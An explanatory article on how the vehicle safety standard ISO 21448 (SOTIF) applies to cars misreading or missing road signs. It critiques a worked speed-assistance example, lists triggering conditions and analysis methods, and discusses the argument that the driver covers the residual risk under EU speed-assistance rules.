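# Misread and Unread Road Signs under the Vehicle Safety Standard ISO 21448

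## How cars read road signs and which safety standards apply

Traffic sign recognition is a vehicle function that finds road signs in a camera image and works out what each one means. Most drivers know it as the small speed-limit symbol on the dashboard. It can misread a 30 sign as an 80, or miss a sign entirely, even when nothing in the car is broken, the lens is clean, and the software runs exactly as its developers wrote it.

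ISO 21448 covers hazards such as misread and unread road signs. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes it as a voluntary standard for the car industry. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has no faults but is not good enough for the situation. There are disputes over what makes the remaining risk from road signs acceptable, and over whether a sign that somebody has altered falls under this standard or the one for cybersecurity.

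### From camera image to vehicle behaviour

Cars read road signs mainly with cameras, because a sign is small and its meaning depends on colour and on fine detail in the symbol, which laser scanners and radar capture poorly. In *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe those other sensors as supplementary, along with digital maps, which can help show which lane a sign applies to. Production cars typically use a single camera behind the windscreen and a cheap chip.

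*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes in detail a research system that does the same job on a small but more powerful computer. A detection network first draws a box around each possible sign in the image, without identifying which sign it is. This network runs only on every third frame, because running the whole chain on every frame slowed the system to about 13 frames a second, less than half the camera's rate. A tracking program gives each box an identity and estimates its position in the frames between, so that successive views of the same sign stay linked. A second network then takes the boxed part of the image, widened by a fifth on each side to include some of the surroundings, and computes a probability for each of 41 sign categories. The most likely category becomes the reading for that moment.

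Blur, glare or a passing lorry can spoil any single view of a sign, so the label may change from one reading to the next. The last step therefore pools the five most recent readings of each tracked sign and takes the most frequent label. Once a label has turned up often enough, and with high enough average confidence, the software locks it, and only another label with clearly higher confidence can replace it. On the test videos, the system found and correctly labelled 64.75 per cent of all sign appearances without this pooling and 75.33 per cent with it. The software can also lock a wrong label if the early views of a sign are bad. Mishra and colleagues added the replacement rule for that case, and they point out that a system that repeats one wrong label all the way past a sign scores perfectly on consistency.

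They also ran three existing sign-recognition models on still images and then on the videos those images came from. On a standard detection score out of 100, the models fell from 90.0 to 60.5, from 90.8 to 70.5 and from 94.5 to 65.7. The drop shows that a good result on photographs is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a moving car. The scores are not error rates for cars on the road, however, because the videos come from India, were mostly recorded at night, and include blurred frames that the image collection left out. The score also counts every frame, whereas a car has many frames in which to read a sign correctly.

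Cars use the sign reading in different ways. The simplest systems display the sign. Others warn a driver who exceeds the speed limit, or send the reading to intelligent speed assistance, which helps the driver stay within the limit. More automated cars use signs to set their own speed, plan manoeuvres and stop at stop signs. A car that reads a sign correctly may still respond wrongly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a recall in the United States of a driving automation system whose maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

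### Who is watching the road

Engineers classify driving automation systems on a six-level scale, based on how driving tasks are divided between the driver and the system. ISO 21448 adopts this scale from SAE International, a US-based engineering association.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot cope | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
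| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who stays ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

For road signs, the main change in driving automation comes between level 2 and level 3. Up to level 2, the driver is supposed to see the same sign as the camera and correct the car if it speeds up for a limit that does not exist. At level 3, a person only has to be ready to take over. From level 4 up, no person checks the car's reading of signs unless the developers build in a human check.

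Koopman and Widen argue that the older safety vocabulary relies on a human driver in two places. The first is controllability, the ability of the driver or others involved to avoid harm once the hazardous behaviour has begun. Engineers rate a hazard partly by its controllability, and the rating becomes awkward when the car has no driver. The second is the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the developers specified the system, such as a certain type of road or dry weather. Without a human driver to judge when the car is leaving those conditions, the car has to detect this by itself and respond safely.

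A display that only shows the speed limit leaves all the driving to the human, so it is level 0 driving automation. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on situational awareness from complex sensors and algorithms, and its scope specifically mentions emergency intervention systems and automation levels 1 to 5. A speed-limit display on its own is therefore a borderline case.

### Three standards, sorted by cause

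The industry divides vehicle hazards among several standards by cause. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts, whether the fault is in hardware or software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities in the vehicle. A wrong speed limit could fall under any of the three. ISO 26262 applies if a defective memory chip turns 30 into 80, ISO 21448 if the classifier misreads a dirty sign, and ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker sends a false limit over the car's data network.

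ISO (2022) concedes that one could regard a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault. A separate standard exists because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses departures from it, so an engineer who follows it alone never has to ask whether the function is good enough. The remedies also differ. Repairs don't help when a camera works as built, so the developers have to write a fuller specification, fit a better sensor, restrict where the function operates, or hand control back to the driver. It is less clear whether ISO 21448 covers altered signs, because it excludes cybersecurity threats and people disagree about whether a sticker on a sign is one.

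### From the 2019 specification to a second edition

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary form that can precede a full standard. It was intended for emergency braking and similar interventions, and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2. ISO allowed its use for higher levels but warned that additional measures might be necessary. A company could claim compliance by listing the document's objectives and arguing that it had achieved them.

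The draft that ISO (2021) put to a vote between January and April 2021 already extended the scope to levels 1 to 5. It also contained a sentence excluding compliance with driving laws, except where breaking them could lead to a safety hazard. This sentence separated the driver's legal duty to obey a sign from the danger of disobeying it. The scope clause of the published standard omits the sentence, but the 2022 definitions are still based on danger alone.

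The full standard followed in June 2022 and runs to 181 pages. It covers all levels of driving automation from 1 upwards, reworks the definitions, and adds a clause on what manufacturers should do after customers have begun to use the function. Two terms from 2019 changed: "triggering event" became "triggering condition", and "performance limitation" became "performance insufficiency".

A second edition is at an early stage of preparation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) has had the status "to be revised" since 14 October 2025, and the project entry *Road vehicles* from the German standards body DIN gives the same day as the start of the new project. The latest recorded step was on 3 July 2026, when ISO began to study a working draft. The scope in DIN's entry still matches the 2022 scope word for word, including the exclusion of cybersecurity threats, though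 an entry at this stage may simply carry over the old text. As of October 2026, the 2022 edition is still in force.

The two related standards, ISO 26262 on functional safety and ISO/SAE 21434 on cybersecurity, are also under revision. The vocabulary part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, had reached a working draft by March 2026. In *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd Edition*, Krzeszewski (2025) listed the changes then planned for the cybersecurity standard and expected none to its scope or structure. So far, there is little evidence that the new editions will settle which standard covers altered signs.

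### The chain from a sign to an injury

ISO 21448 divides the path from a road scene to an injury into steps. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that activates a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the developers' specification or a limit on how well the system carries it out. If the insufficiency lies in one component, such as the camera software, that component produces a wrong output, called an output insufficiency. Alone or together with wrong outputs from other components, it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole vehicle that can lead to harm. Harm follows only if the scenario also puts somebody in danger and the people involved fail to get control in time.

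One of the standard's own examples shows these links, although it does not involve sign reading. A car's automated emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard for some seconds. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake. ISO does not specify it, but it could be an overhead sign just beyond the crest of a hill. The functional insufficiency is a performance insufficiency in the braking system, such as low accuracy of perception. The output insufficiency is the software's report of a vehicle that does not exist, and the hazardous behaviour is the braking. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on how close the car behind is and how quickly its driver reacts. The 2019 version of the example stopped at the braking, so a reader could take the misidentification itself for the trigger. The 2022 text places the trigger in the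 scene and the insufficiency in the system.

A second example is an uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification, so the system cannot process it properly. The software of Mishra and colleagues, which has 41 categories, would have this problem with any sign outside them. It would have no correct label to choose, so the best available outcome would be "unknown", and more training on the 41 categories would not help. Zhao and colleagues list rare categories and regional differences in sign systems among the field's open problems, so this kind of gap is ordinary.

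In the third example, a driver switches on a motorway function in town, and the car neither detects nor reacts to a stop sign. ISO calls this direct misuse and, where it is reasonably foreseeable, treats it as a potential triggering condition, as it does fog or low sun. The manufacturer has to analyse it even though the mistake is the driver's. Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep at level 2, makes the consequences of a missed sign harder to control but does not cause the car to miss it. Neither term covers deliberate changes to the system itself.

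*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which extends ISO's model for systems that use machine learning, treats a detector's failure to notice an object as an output error. It counts the object itself as part of the triggering condition, along with anything that helped to hide it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. By this definition, a faded sign that the detector misses is part of the triggering condition for that error.

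*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that the standard's definitions are circular, because its figures present hazardous behaviour as the result of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, while the definitions of both terms already refer to hazardous behaviour. In practice, an analyst therefore cannot call a misread sign a functional insufficiency by looking at the camera software alone. Someone first has to show that the misreading could make the car do something dangerous. Until then, ISO calls it a "potential functional insufficiency".

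### Known and unknown scenarios

A manufacturer can only analyse the scenarios that its engineers have thought of. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A clean speed-limit sign in daylight, for example, is known and not hazardous. An overhead sign that sets off the brakes is known and hazardous once a test driver has reported it. An untried combination of a temporary sign, a low sun and a bend may be unknown and hazardous. Odd signs that no engineer has considered, but that the car passes without any ill effect, are unknown and not hazardous.

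Development is supposed to shrink the two hazardous areas by finding unknown cases and by changing the design so that known ones are no longer dangerous. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), engineers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios one by one. For unknown scenarios, they can only argue from statistics, for example from long test drives, that the risk is within a limit set beforehand. The same work notes that triggering conditions and scenarios often occur together, which matters when a manufacturer claims that a risky situation is rare. For example, low sun and temporary signs are both more likely on some roads than on others.

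According to Koopman and Widen, the method assumes that developers can make the specification complete enough before the car goes on sale. Road signs weaken this assumption somewhat, because road authorities keep inventing and moving them after the sale. The 2022 operation clause partly addresses this problem. It calls for manufacturers to keep monitoring for SOTIF problems in the field and to resolve them, so an unknown hazardous sign can become a known one even after customers have encountered it.

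## Analysing a misread speed sign step by step

ISO 21448 divides the analysis of a function into clauses. Clause 5 covers the specification, Clause 6 the hazards and their risk, Clause 7 the causes, Clause 8 changes to the design, Clause 9 the test strategy, Clause 10 the known scenarios and Clause 11 the unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any point, the developers change the design and repeat the steps.

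*Validation of Safety of the Intended Functionality for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2023 conference paper by Khan and Vijay from the engineering company Tata Elxsi, gives a worked example for speed signs, taking intelligent speed assistance through the whole series of steps. The paper follows the 2019 edition of the standard, although the 2022 edition was already out. The two editions number these clauses alike, but the paper uses the older term "triggering event".

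### Specification (Clause 5)

The example specifies a function that uses a front camera to read the speed limit from road signs and slows the car if it is going faster than that. It never speeds the car up, so if it misreads a 30 sign as an 80, the driver only loses some help in keeping to the limit. If it reads a limit that is too low, the car brakes for no reason.

ISO expects more than this from Clause 5, including the situations in which the function is active, its authority over the car's motion, its known limitations and their countermeasures, and its warnings to the driver. Khan and Vijay don't specify how hard the function may brake, how certain a reading must be before the car acts on it, whether a limit applies to every lane, or when the limit ends. Each of these gaps could be an insufficiency of specification. ISO also tells designers to consider wrong values that a component reports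 with high confidence, since a system may be designed to ignore only the doubtful ones. A large, cleanly printed number on a billboard could produce such a value.

In one test scenario, a car travelling at 60 km/h approaches a 40 km/h sign on a four-lane road, behind another car doing 35 km/h. The expected result is that the car slows for the sign and keeps a safe distance from the car in front. Keeping a distance is the job of adaptive cruise control, which the function's two-sentence specification doesn't mention, so a tester could fail the function for lacking something that nobody had specified.

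### Hazards and risk (Clause 6)

Clause 6 covers what the car might do and who might get hurt, while Clause 7 covers the causes. Khan and Vijay identify one hazard, an unwanted speed adjustment that leads to a collision. In their hazardous event, the function slows the car on a motorway without good reason and the car behind runs into it.

The analysis uses the severity and controllability ratings from ISO 26262. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Under the 2019 edition of ISO 21448, a hazard needs no further work if either rating is zero. Khan and Vijay give "S>0" and "C>0", reasoning that the following driver might not brake in time and that the car's own driver might rely on the function and take control too late. The risk is therefore not acceptable,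 and the analysis continues.

These ratings establish only that neither value is zero. The speeds before and after the braking are still given only as x and y, and the impact speed as "v ≥ x km/h". ISO uses the same placeholders in its example of unintended emergency braking, but that example is a template. A real function needs actual numbers, because without a figure for the braking, nobody can tell a nuisance from a serious crash. Suppose the second car is half a second behind at 100 km/h, which is about 14 metres, and its driver needs two seconds to start braking. If the first car slows at 1 m/s², the gap shrinks by 2 metres in that time, and the second driver still has enough room to brake. At 5 m/s² it shrinks by 10 metres, the cars are closing at 36 km/h, and they collide even if the second driver then brakes as hard as the first car.

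ISO 26262 assigns an integrity level to hazards from faults, but ISO 21448 assigns none to SOTIF hazards. The lowest class in ISO 26262 is QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a persistent misunderstanding that QM-rated components have no SOTIF hazards, which often leads companies to leave QM-rated AI components out of rigorous safety evaluation. This is likely to happen with a sign reader, because its faults may look minor enough for a QM rating even though it can misread a sign without any fault.

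### Causes (Clause 7)

Khan and Vijay give the triggering event as "Misreading of sign boards on road", but in the terms of the 2022 edition, a misreading is an output insufficiency. The triggering condition in their example is a roadside billboard showing the number of lives saved, and the performance insufficiency is the camera software's limited ability to tell that number from a speed limit. The distinction matters because a test engineer can't set up a misreading, only the conditions that might trigger one, such as billboards with numbers of different sizes, colours and borders.

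Clause 7 also covers whether the car's response to the triggering condition is acceptable. The 2019 edition sets two tests. The probability of a hazardous event must be below a target value, and there must be no scenario in which a particular car systematically goes wrong, even if such cases are very rare across the whole fleet. ISO's example is a structure that always makes the emergency braking system brake too hard. A billboard on somebody's commute fits this description well, because the fleet as a whole may hardly ever pass it while one driver passes it every morning, and software that gets nearly the same image each time is likely to make the same mistake.

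Khan and Vijay apply only the probability test, using a rating of exposure, which in ISO 26262 expresses how often the relevant driving situation arises. They rate exposure as "E>0", take E0 as the target, and conclude that the triggering event is not acceptable. Their assessment does not use any measurement of how often the camera software mistakes a billboard for a sign.

### The map check and the handover to the driver (Clause 8)

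Khan and Vijay combine two of the remedies that ISO 21448 allows, an improvement to the system and a handover to the driver. The function compares the camera's reading with the lane's speed limit in a high-definition map. If the two differ, the driver gets an alert to take over speed control and adjust the speed.

The comparison with the map is a reasonable idea, because otherwise a single misreading is enough to slow the car. ISO calls such a weakness in the camera software a single-point functional insufficiency. With the comparison, the car should slow for a false limit only if the map is also wrong, so the weakness becomes a multiple-point insufficiency. Whether the design achieves this depends on what the car does while the alert is on, which Khan and Vijay do not specify. If the car holds its 100 km/h, the billboard is harmless even if the driver ignores the alert. If the car starts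 to slow, the driver has to react quickly, and the people in the car behind are still in danger.

The comparison gives different results depending on which source is right:

| Camera | Map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the sign correctly | Correct | Values agree and the car slows when it should |
| Reads a billboard as a limit | Correct | Alert about a limit that does not exist |
| Reads a temporary limit correctly | Out of date | Alert about a limit that does exist |
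| Reads a false limit | Wrong, with the same value | Values agree and the car slows for no reason |
| Misses the sign | Correct | No camera value to compare, so no alert |

The driver gets the same alert for a billboard as for roadworks and has to look at the road to find out which it is, because comparing the camera with the map shows that they disagree but not which is right. The camera is most useful for reading temporary and recent limits that the map lacks, but with this function the driver has to determine the limit at every such sign.

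Sign-reading errors and map errors also last for different lengths of time. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024), a study by engineers at the chip maker NXP and Dutch research institutes, lists a wrong sign reading and a wrong map as separate output insufficiencies. It classes sign errors as sporadic or long and map errors as long only. A second reading a moment later may therefore correct a misread sign, but it will not correct an old map.

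Khan and Vijay rejected the original design partly because the driver might not take control in time, but their remedy also asks the driver to take control. An alert can help by telling the driver that something is wrong, but ISO accepts a handover as a measure only if the transition is controllable and adds no risk for the driver, and the example gives no reaction times. Fu and colleagues similarly object that two other designs that pass control to a person may leave that person too little time. There is a larger dispute over whether drivers can be relied on at all.

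ISO's lane-keeping example has much the same structure as its speed example, including the phrase about the driver's controllability, but it supports the claim with studies on test persons, for instance in a driving simulator. In ISO's emergency-braking example, the remedy is to limit how long or how hard the car may brake. For speed assistance, a cap on braking would reduce the danger from a billboard without relying on the map or the driver. But the car would also slow more gently for real signs, and so enter some lower-limit zones too fast.

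### Testing known and unknown scenarios (Clauses 9 to 11)

Khan and Vijay repeat the steps with the map check in place and find the risk acceptable. They reach this conclusion before describing any tests, and they report no error rate.

Their main test is a simulation of the billboard. The car is travelling at 100 km/h with another close behind, the software reads the number of lives saved as a speed limit, the comparison with the map reveals the difference, and the driver gets an alert. This shows that the comparison works when the map is right, as it is here because the tester set its value. Two more tests cover a speed sign on a foggy road and one on a motorway at night. Khan and Vijay do not give the density of the fog, the distance at which the software read the sign, or the number of runs. A last simulation connects the sign detection and control software to a model of the car, which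 reads a single 40 sign once at 60 km/h and slows to 40. They leave tests in a real vehicle to future work.

Tests can be more exact. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, analyse the emergency brake of a robot vehicle that detects obstacles with laser scanners. They define heavy fog as visibility below 200 metres, and heavy snow as visibility below 500 metres with more than 5 millimetres of precipitation an hour. With limits like these, another team could repeat a fog test or show that it was too easy.

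Khan and Vijay also use the simulations as evidence of "sufficient controllability" by the driver, but they mention no human driver taking part. The simulations show that the alert goes out, but they can't show that anyone responds to it in time.

For unknown scenarios, ISO lists methods such as long-term test drives, tests with whole fleets, randomised inputs and comparison with existing systems, and it expects developers to justify the length of the tests. For perception systems, it advises developers to collect data at dusk and dawn, on poorly maintained roads, and in places like Las Vegas at night, where there are far more light sources than on a normal road. It also suggests telling test drivers that they are there to judge the sound system, presumably so that they drive as they normally would.

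Khan and Vijay name long-term drives, randomised tests and worst-case analysis, and conclude that the risk complies with GAMAB, a French principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones. They give no distance driven, no existing system for comparison and no results, so the example does not support their conclusion, which may still be right.

The paper's stated aim, though, is to explain a method, and the standard's own examples are not strict either. In the ISO emergency-braking example, the developers remove every known cause of false braking except a drinks can moving in front of the car, which they accept on the assumption that this is very rare. A company that copied either example for a production car would have a safety file with the right headings but little evidence.

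### When the car misses the sign

The billboard makes a car slow down when it should not. In the opposite case, the car fails to slow down, for example because it passes a 60 sign before roadworks at 100 km/h without reading it. This endangers the road workers, the occupants and whoever is in front, but hardly affects the car behind. Drivers notice when their car brakes for no reason, but they get no cue when it fails to slow down.

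The map check does not help here, because it starts from a value the camera has detected. The developers could add a rule that the function uses the map's limit whenever the camera sees no sign. This would cover a permanent sign behind a tree, but not the roadworks, because the map does not contain the temporary limit.

A missed stop sign differs even more from the billboard case. Speed assistance does not act on stop signs, so this case concerns cars that drive themselves through junctions. The likely accident is a side impact with crossing traffic, and the car's speed matters much less than whether anybody is coming. According to ISO, unintended braking causes a rear crash only if a vehicle is following, and developers can account for how often one is when they set a target. For a stop sign, they need the frequency of crossing traffic instead. The controllability rating also changes at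 level 4. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues use C3, the worst class, throughout their analysis because their robot has no backup operator.

Their results illustrate why the two directions need separate ratings. The laser scanners can mistakenly detect heavy fog as an object, so the robot brakes unnecessarily, which they rate S1 for severity and E2 for exposure. Heavy snow shortens the scanners' range, so the robot may brake too late for a real obstacle, which they rate S2 and E1. A single rating for "perception errors in bad weather" would have obscured the fact that the less frequent hazard is the more severe one.

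The remedies can also conflict. If the developers let the software act on less certain readings, the car misses fewer signs but more often mistakes a billboard for a speed sign and acts on it. ISO therefore suggests separate limits on how often a function may act when it should not and how often it may fail to act when it should.

Missed signs and false limits also differ in timing. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a detector can miss an obstacle for a moment without harm, because the car can brake harder afterwards, whereas a persistent miss leads to a collision. Missing a sign is worse in one respect, because the car soon passes it. If the software can read a sign from 50 metres away, a car at 100 km/h has less than two seconds to read it. A miss is harmful only if it lasts for all of that time, but the software accepts a false limit after enough wrong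 readings in a row to satisfy its confirmation rule.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima find such cases with guide words like "no", "more" and "less", a technique from hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP). For a speed function, "more" describes a car that slows too much and "no" describes a car that doesn't slow at all. Khan and Vijay analyse only the hazard of slowing too much. Yet their fog and night tests check whether the camera can read a sign, which relates mainly to the hazard of not slowing. If the car had failed those tests, they would have had no rated hazard to connect the failure to.

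### Triggering conditions for road signs

A billboard is one of many conditions that can lead to a wrong reading or no reading. The table lists ten of them and classifies the insufficiency each one activates as a gap in the specification or a limit on performance, the two kinds in ISO 21448.

| Triggering condition | Typical wrong output | Insufficiency it activates | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch or lorry hides the sign | No reading, or a wrong digit | Software needs a fuller or longer view | Performance |
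| Dirt on the sign | Wrong digit, or no reading | Classifier tolerates too little change in the symbol | Performance |
| Fading | No reading | Detector depends on strong colour | Performance |
| Glare from a low sun | No reading | Camera cannot capture very bright and very dark areas together | Performance |
| Fog | Late reading, or none | Camera's range is too short for the car's speed | Performance |
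| Flickering electronic sign | Digit with parts missing | Camera's exposure is shorter than the lamps' on-off cycle | Performance |
| Sign for an exit lane | Right number, wrong lane | No rule for matching signs to lanes | Specification |
| Speed-limit sticker on a lorry | Limit that applies only to the lorry | No rule that excludes signs on vehicles | Specification |
| Lookalike, such as a billboard number | Limit that does not exist | Classifier cannot separate signs from similar patterns | Performance |
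| Unfamiliar national variant | No reading, or the nearest known sign | Sign is missing from the specified set | Specification |

Some entries depend on what a particular company specified. If the developers never required the camera to read electronic signs, a misreading caused by flicker shows a gap in the specification. If they wrote a rule for exit lanes but the software still assigns the sign to the wrong lane, the software has a performance insufficiency. The developers may also have excluded fog from the conditions for which they designed the function, in which case the car has to recognise the fog and switch the function off, or at least warn the driver.

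Classifying the error helps identify the remedy. More training images may well help with faded signs, but they won't supply the missing rule about lorries. In the lorry and exit-lane cases, the camera software reads the number correctly, but the car still slows on an open motorway. A test that counts only correct readings would record these cases as successes.

### How analysts find triggering conditions

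ISO describes two directions of search, which a team can follow in parallel. The team can start from the known limits of the components and look for scenarios in which they would cause trouble. It can also start from road conditions and foreseeable misuse, and look for system limits that they might expose. VDA's *TRS Yellow Volume* (2025), a guide from the German car industry's association, treats SOTIF analysis, HAZOP and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as separate methods and includes advice on choosing among methods.

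A fault tree starts from a hazardous behaviour and works backwards through its possible causes. For a car that slows without reason, the branches could be a false reading, a correct reading for the wrong lane, and an old limit that is still active after the roadworks have ended. The causes of a false reading include billboards and damaged signs. The tree uses an "and" to join causes that must occur together. The map check appears this way because the car slows only if the camera's reading is wrong and the map matches it.

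Czarnecki and Kuwajima analyse patterns of error over time, such as the total time for which a detector misses an obstacle on the approach, whereas an ordinary fault tree treats a misreading as something that either happens or does not. They work back from the dangerous behaviour of the vehicle to the weakest error pattern that could cause it, and then to an upper limit on how often a component may produce that pattern. Their case study is about automatic speed control behind other vehicles. An equivalent analysis for speed signs would work out how many false readings in a row it takes to get past the confirmation rule, and then test how often billboards produce that many.

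STPA, which ISO 21448 suggests for this purpose, treats the function as a control loop in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about its state. In speed assistance, the software and the driver are both controllers, the process is the car's speed, and the feedback comes from the camera, the map and the speedometer. For each command, here "slow down", the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong moment, or to keep it up for too long or too short a time. The dangerous cases for road signs include a missed roadworks limit, a billboard mistaken for a speed sign, a sign that the software reads only after the car has passed it, and a limit that the software keeps applying after it has ended.

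The analyst then looks for the causes of each case, including those that arise from how the controllers interact. A driver whose car has slowed by itself at the last ten signs may wait for it to do so at the eleventh. Every component can be working as specified when this happens, so an analysis of the camera alone would probably not find this cause.

STPA has its own vocabulary, which doesn't include the ISO 21448 terms "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency". In *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, Ahlbrecht therefore translates between the two sets of terms and extends the method. Graubohm and Loba (2024) discuss STPA critically using an example and propose their own additions. A team that uses STPA for ISO 21448 therefore has to choose among several versions of it.

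Models of perception error start the analysis in the middle, with the wrong outputs. Fu and colleagues watched 32 public videos of automated test cars, a little over ten hours of footage, and compared the road with the display inside the car. They found 71 scenarios with wrong outputs and judged that 62 of them could have ended in a collision or a dangerous situation. From these videos and official reports, they drew up 16 types of output insufficiency, one of which covers wrong recognition of signs, traffic lights and lane markings. For each type, an analyst can ask which road conditions would produce it. The videos don't give reliable frequencies, because the observers could see only the errors that reached the display and had to judge the danger themselves.

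Fu and colleagues also classified more than 2,500 reports of test cars in California leaving automated mode in 2021. Insufficiencies caused five times as many of these events as faults did, which suggests that analysing only faults would miss most of the problems.

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues start with the conditions the developers designed the function for. They vary these using a database that branches from broad categories, such as environmental conditions, down to entries like heavy snow. In the first round, they add only one condition at a time to the basic scenario so that they can tell what caused a hazard. This misses hazards that occur only when two conditions combine, such as a faded sign and low sun.

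### Why no list is complete

There are too many combinations of conditions to check them all. The 2019 edition has a list of factors for building scenarios, which ISO calls "not comprehensive". It contains 7 kinds of weather, 4 times of day, 16 road shapes, 6 road conditions and 10 manoeuvres of the car. Taking one entry from each gives 26,880 combinations, some of them absurd, before anyone adds other traffic. The list includes signs beside and above the road, but not dirt, fading or damage on them. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) similarly notes that the examples in the standard's advice on testing perception are not comprehensive and leave the concrete tests open.

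STPA can come closer to completeness for one part of the problem, because an analyst can show that every command in the model has gone through the same set of questions. The reasons why a command might go wrong are still open-ended, however, and the analysis can miss hazards if the model of the control loop is incomplete or wrong. For example, an analyst who leaves the map out of the model will not find the hazards of an outdated map.

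Software that learns from examples can fail in ways that no checklist fully covers. ISO warns that such a system may have learned coincidental correlations in its training data instead of the essential characteristics. For instance, a sign reader might depend on the grey post under the sign and so fail on signs fixed to a wall. Analysts would be unlikely to list wall mounting as a triggering condition until a car had missed such a sign.

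Clause 11 covers conditions like this. But a long test drive that finds no new ones shows only that they are rare on the roads the test cars used. They can be more common in a different country or where a new type of sign appears.

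## The case that the driver covers the remaining risk

Because no list of triggering conditions is complete, every sign reader goes on sale with some errors left in it. The manufacturer has to argue that the residual risk, which remains after all safety measures, is acceptable. For driver assistance, the simplest argument is that the driver covers this risk, because the sign reader is only an aid, the driver can see the same sign, and a wrong reading is easy to correct.

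The strongest form of this argument compares the car with one that has no sign reader, where the driver has to read every sign. A driver who has seen the sign ignores a display that shows 80 in a 30 zone and is no worse off, while one who has missed the sign benefits if the display is right. Cameras and people also tend to make different mistakes. A camera may take the number on a billboard for a speed limit, which a person is unlikely to do, and a person may miss a sign while looking in the mirror. As long as the driver keeps reading signs, even a mediocre aid should reduce the number of missed limits.

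### How the argument enters the standard

The argument relies on a rule in ISO 21448 that a hazard rated zero for severity or for controllability ("controllable in general") needs no further work. The 2022 edition keeps this rule from ISO (2019). According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, the 2022 edition requires manufacturers to determine only whether severity and controllability are zero, and to document evidence for any zero. A manufacturer with good evidence that drivers can generally control a false slowing therefore doesn't have to establish how often the camera misreads a sign.

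Such evidence can come from a comparison with something drivers already cope with. ISO's example is an unwanted steering movement by a lane-keeping system, which developers might compare to a gust of side wind. ISO uses this comparison to support an acceptance criterion, but it could equally support a controllability rating. For a function that reads signs, the equivalent would be a car ahead whose driver lifts off the accelerator. Following drivers deal with that all the time, so there is a good case that they can also cope with a function that slows the car no harder. The comparison doesn't support a function that brakes hard.

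*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* objects that "controllable in general" still leaves a low probability of harm, and that the standard leaves exposure out of the rating, so nobody has to multiply that probability by the number of times the hazard arises. Suppose that people control all but one in a million false slowings. A million cars that each slow falsely once a month would then produce 12 uncontrolled events a year. Whether 12 is acceptable depends on how serious they are, but a rating of zero ends the analysis before that is considered.

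The 2019 edition did not rely completely on the driver either. When several cars with adaptive cruise control follow one another, long delays in their control loops can cause an accordion effect that builds up until one car's system can no longer brake hard enough and its driver has to intervene. ISO remarked that this situation might count as controllable, but that developers might still have to analyse the build-up. It also allowed analysts to assume that the people involved react late or not at all.

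### Speed assistance in EU law

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) makes the driver argument in its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the binding text. The regulation sets the technical requirements for intelligent speed assistance, which EU law requires in new cars, vans, buses and lorries. Recital 6 lists reasons why a system may get ambiguous information: missing, vandalised, manipulated or otherwise damaged signs, wrongly placed signs, bad weather, and complicated or implicit limits. It therefore describes speed assistance as a "best-effort" system and holds the driver "always responsible for adhering to the relevant traffic rules". Under Recital 8, the requirements should not exceed the ability of an average human driver or call for self-driving capability.

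In the recital, the Commission treats manipulated signs, which somebody may have changed to deceive cars, the same way it treats snow. The recital is also narrower than the safety argument, because it makes the driver responsible only for obeying traffic rules. If a car slows for a billboard on a motorway and the car behind runs into it, the first driver has broken no speed limit. In ISO 21448, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, so making the driver responsible changes the risk only if the driver then behaves differently.

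The binding requirements in Annex I support the argument more strongly, because they make errors easier to correct. Manufacturers may choose a function that only warns the driver. A warning sound may last no more than five seconds, so a false limit does little more than annoy the driver. Manufacturers may instead choose a function that slows the vehicle. In cars and vans it may use the brakes, but it may not decelerate the vehicle at more than 3 m/s², and the driver must be able to override it by pressing the accelerator harder, without pushing it all the way down.

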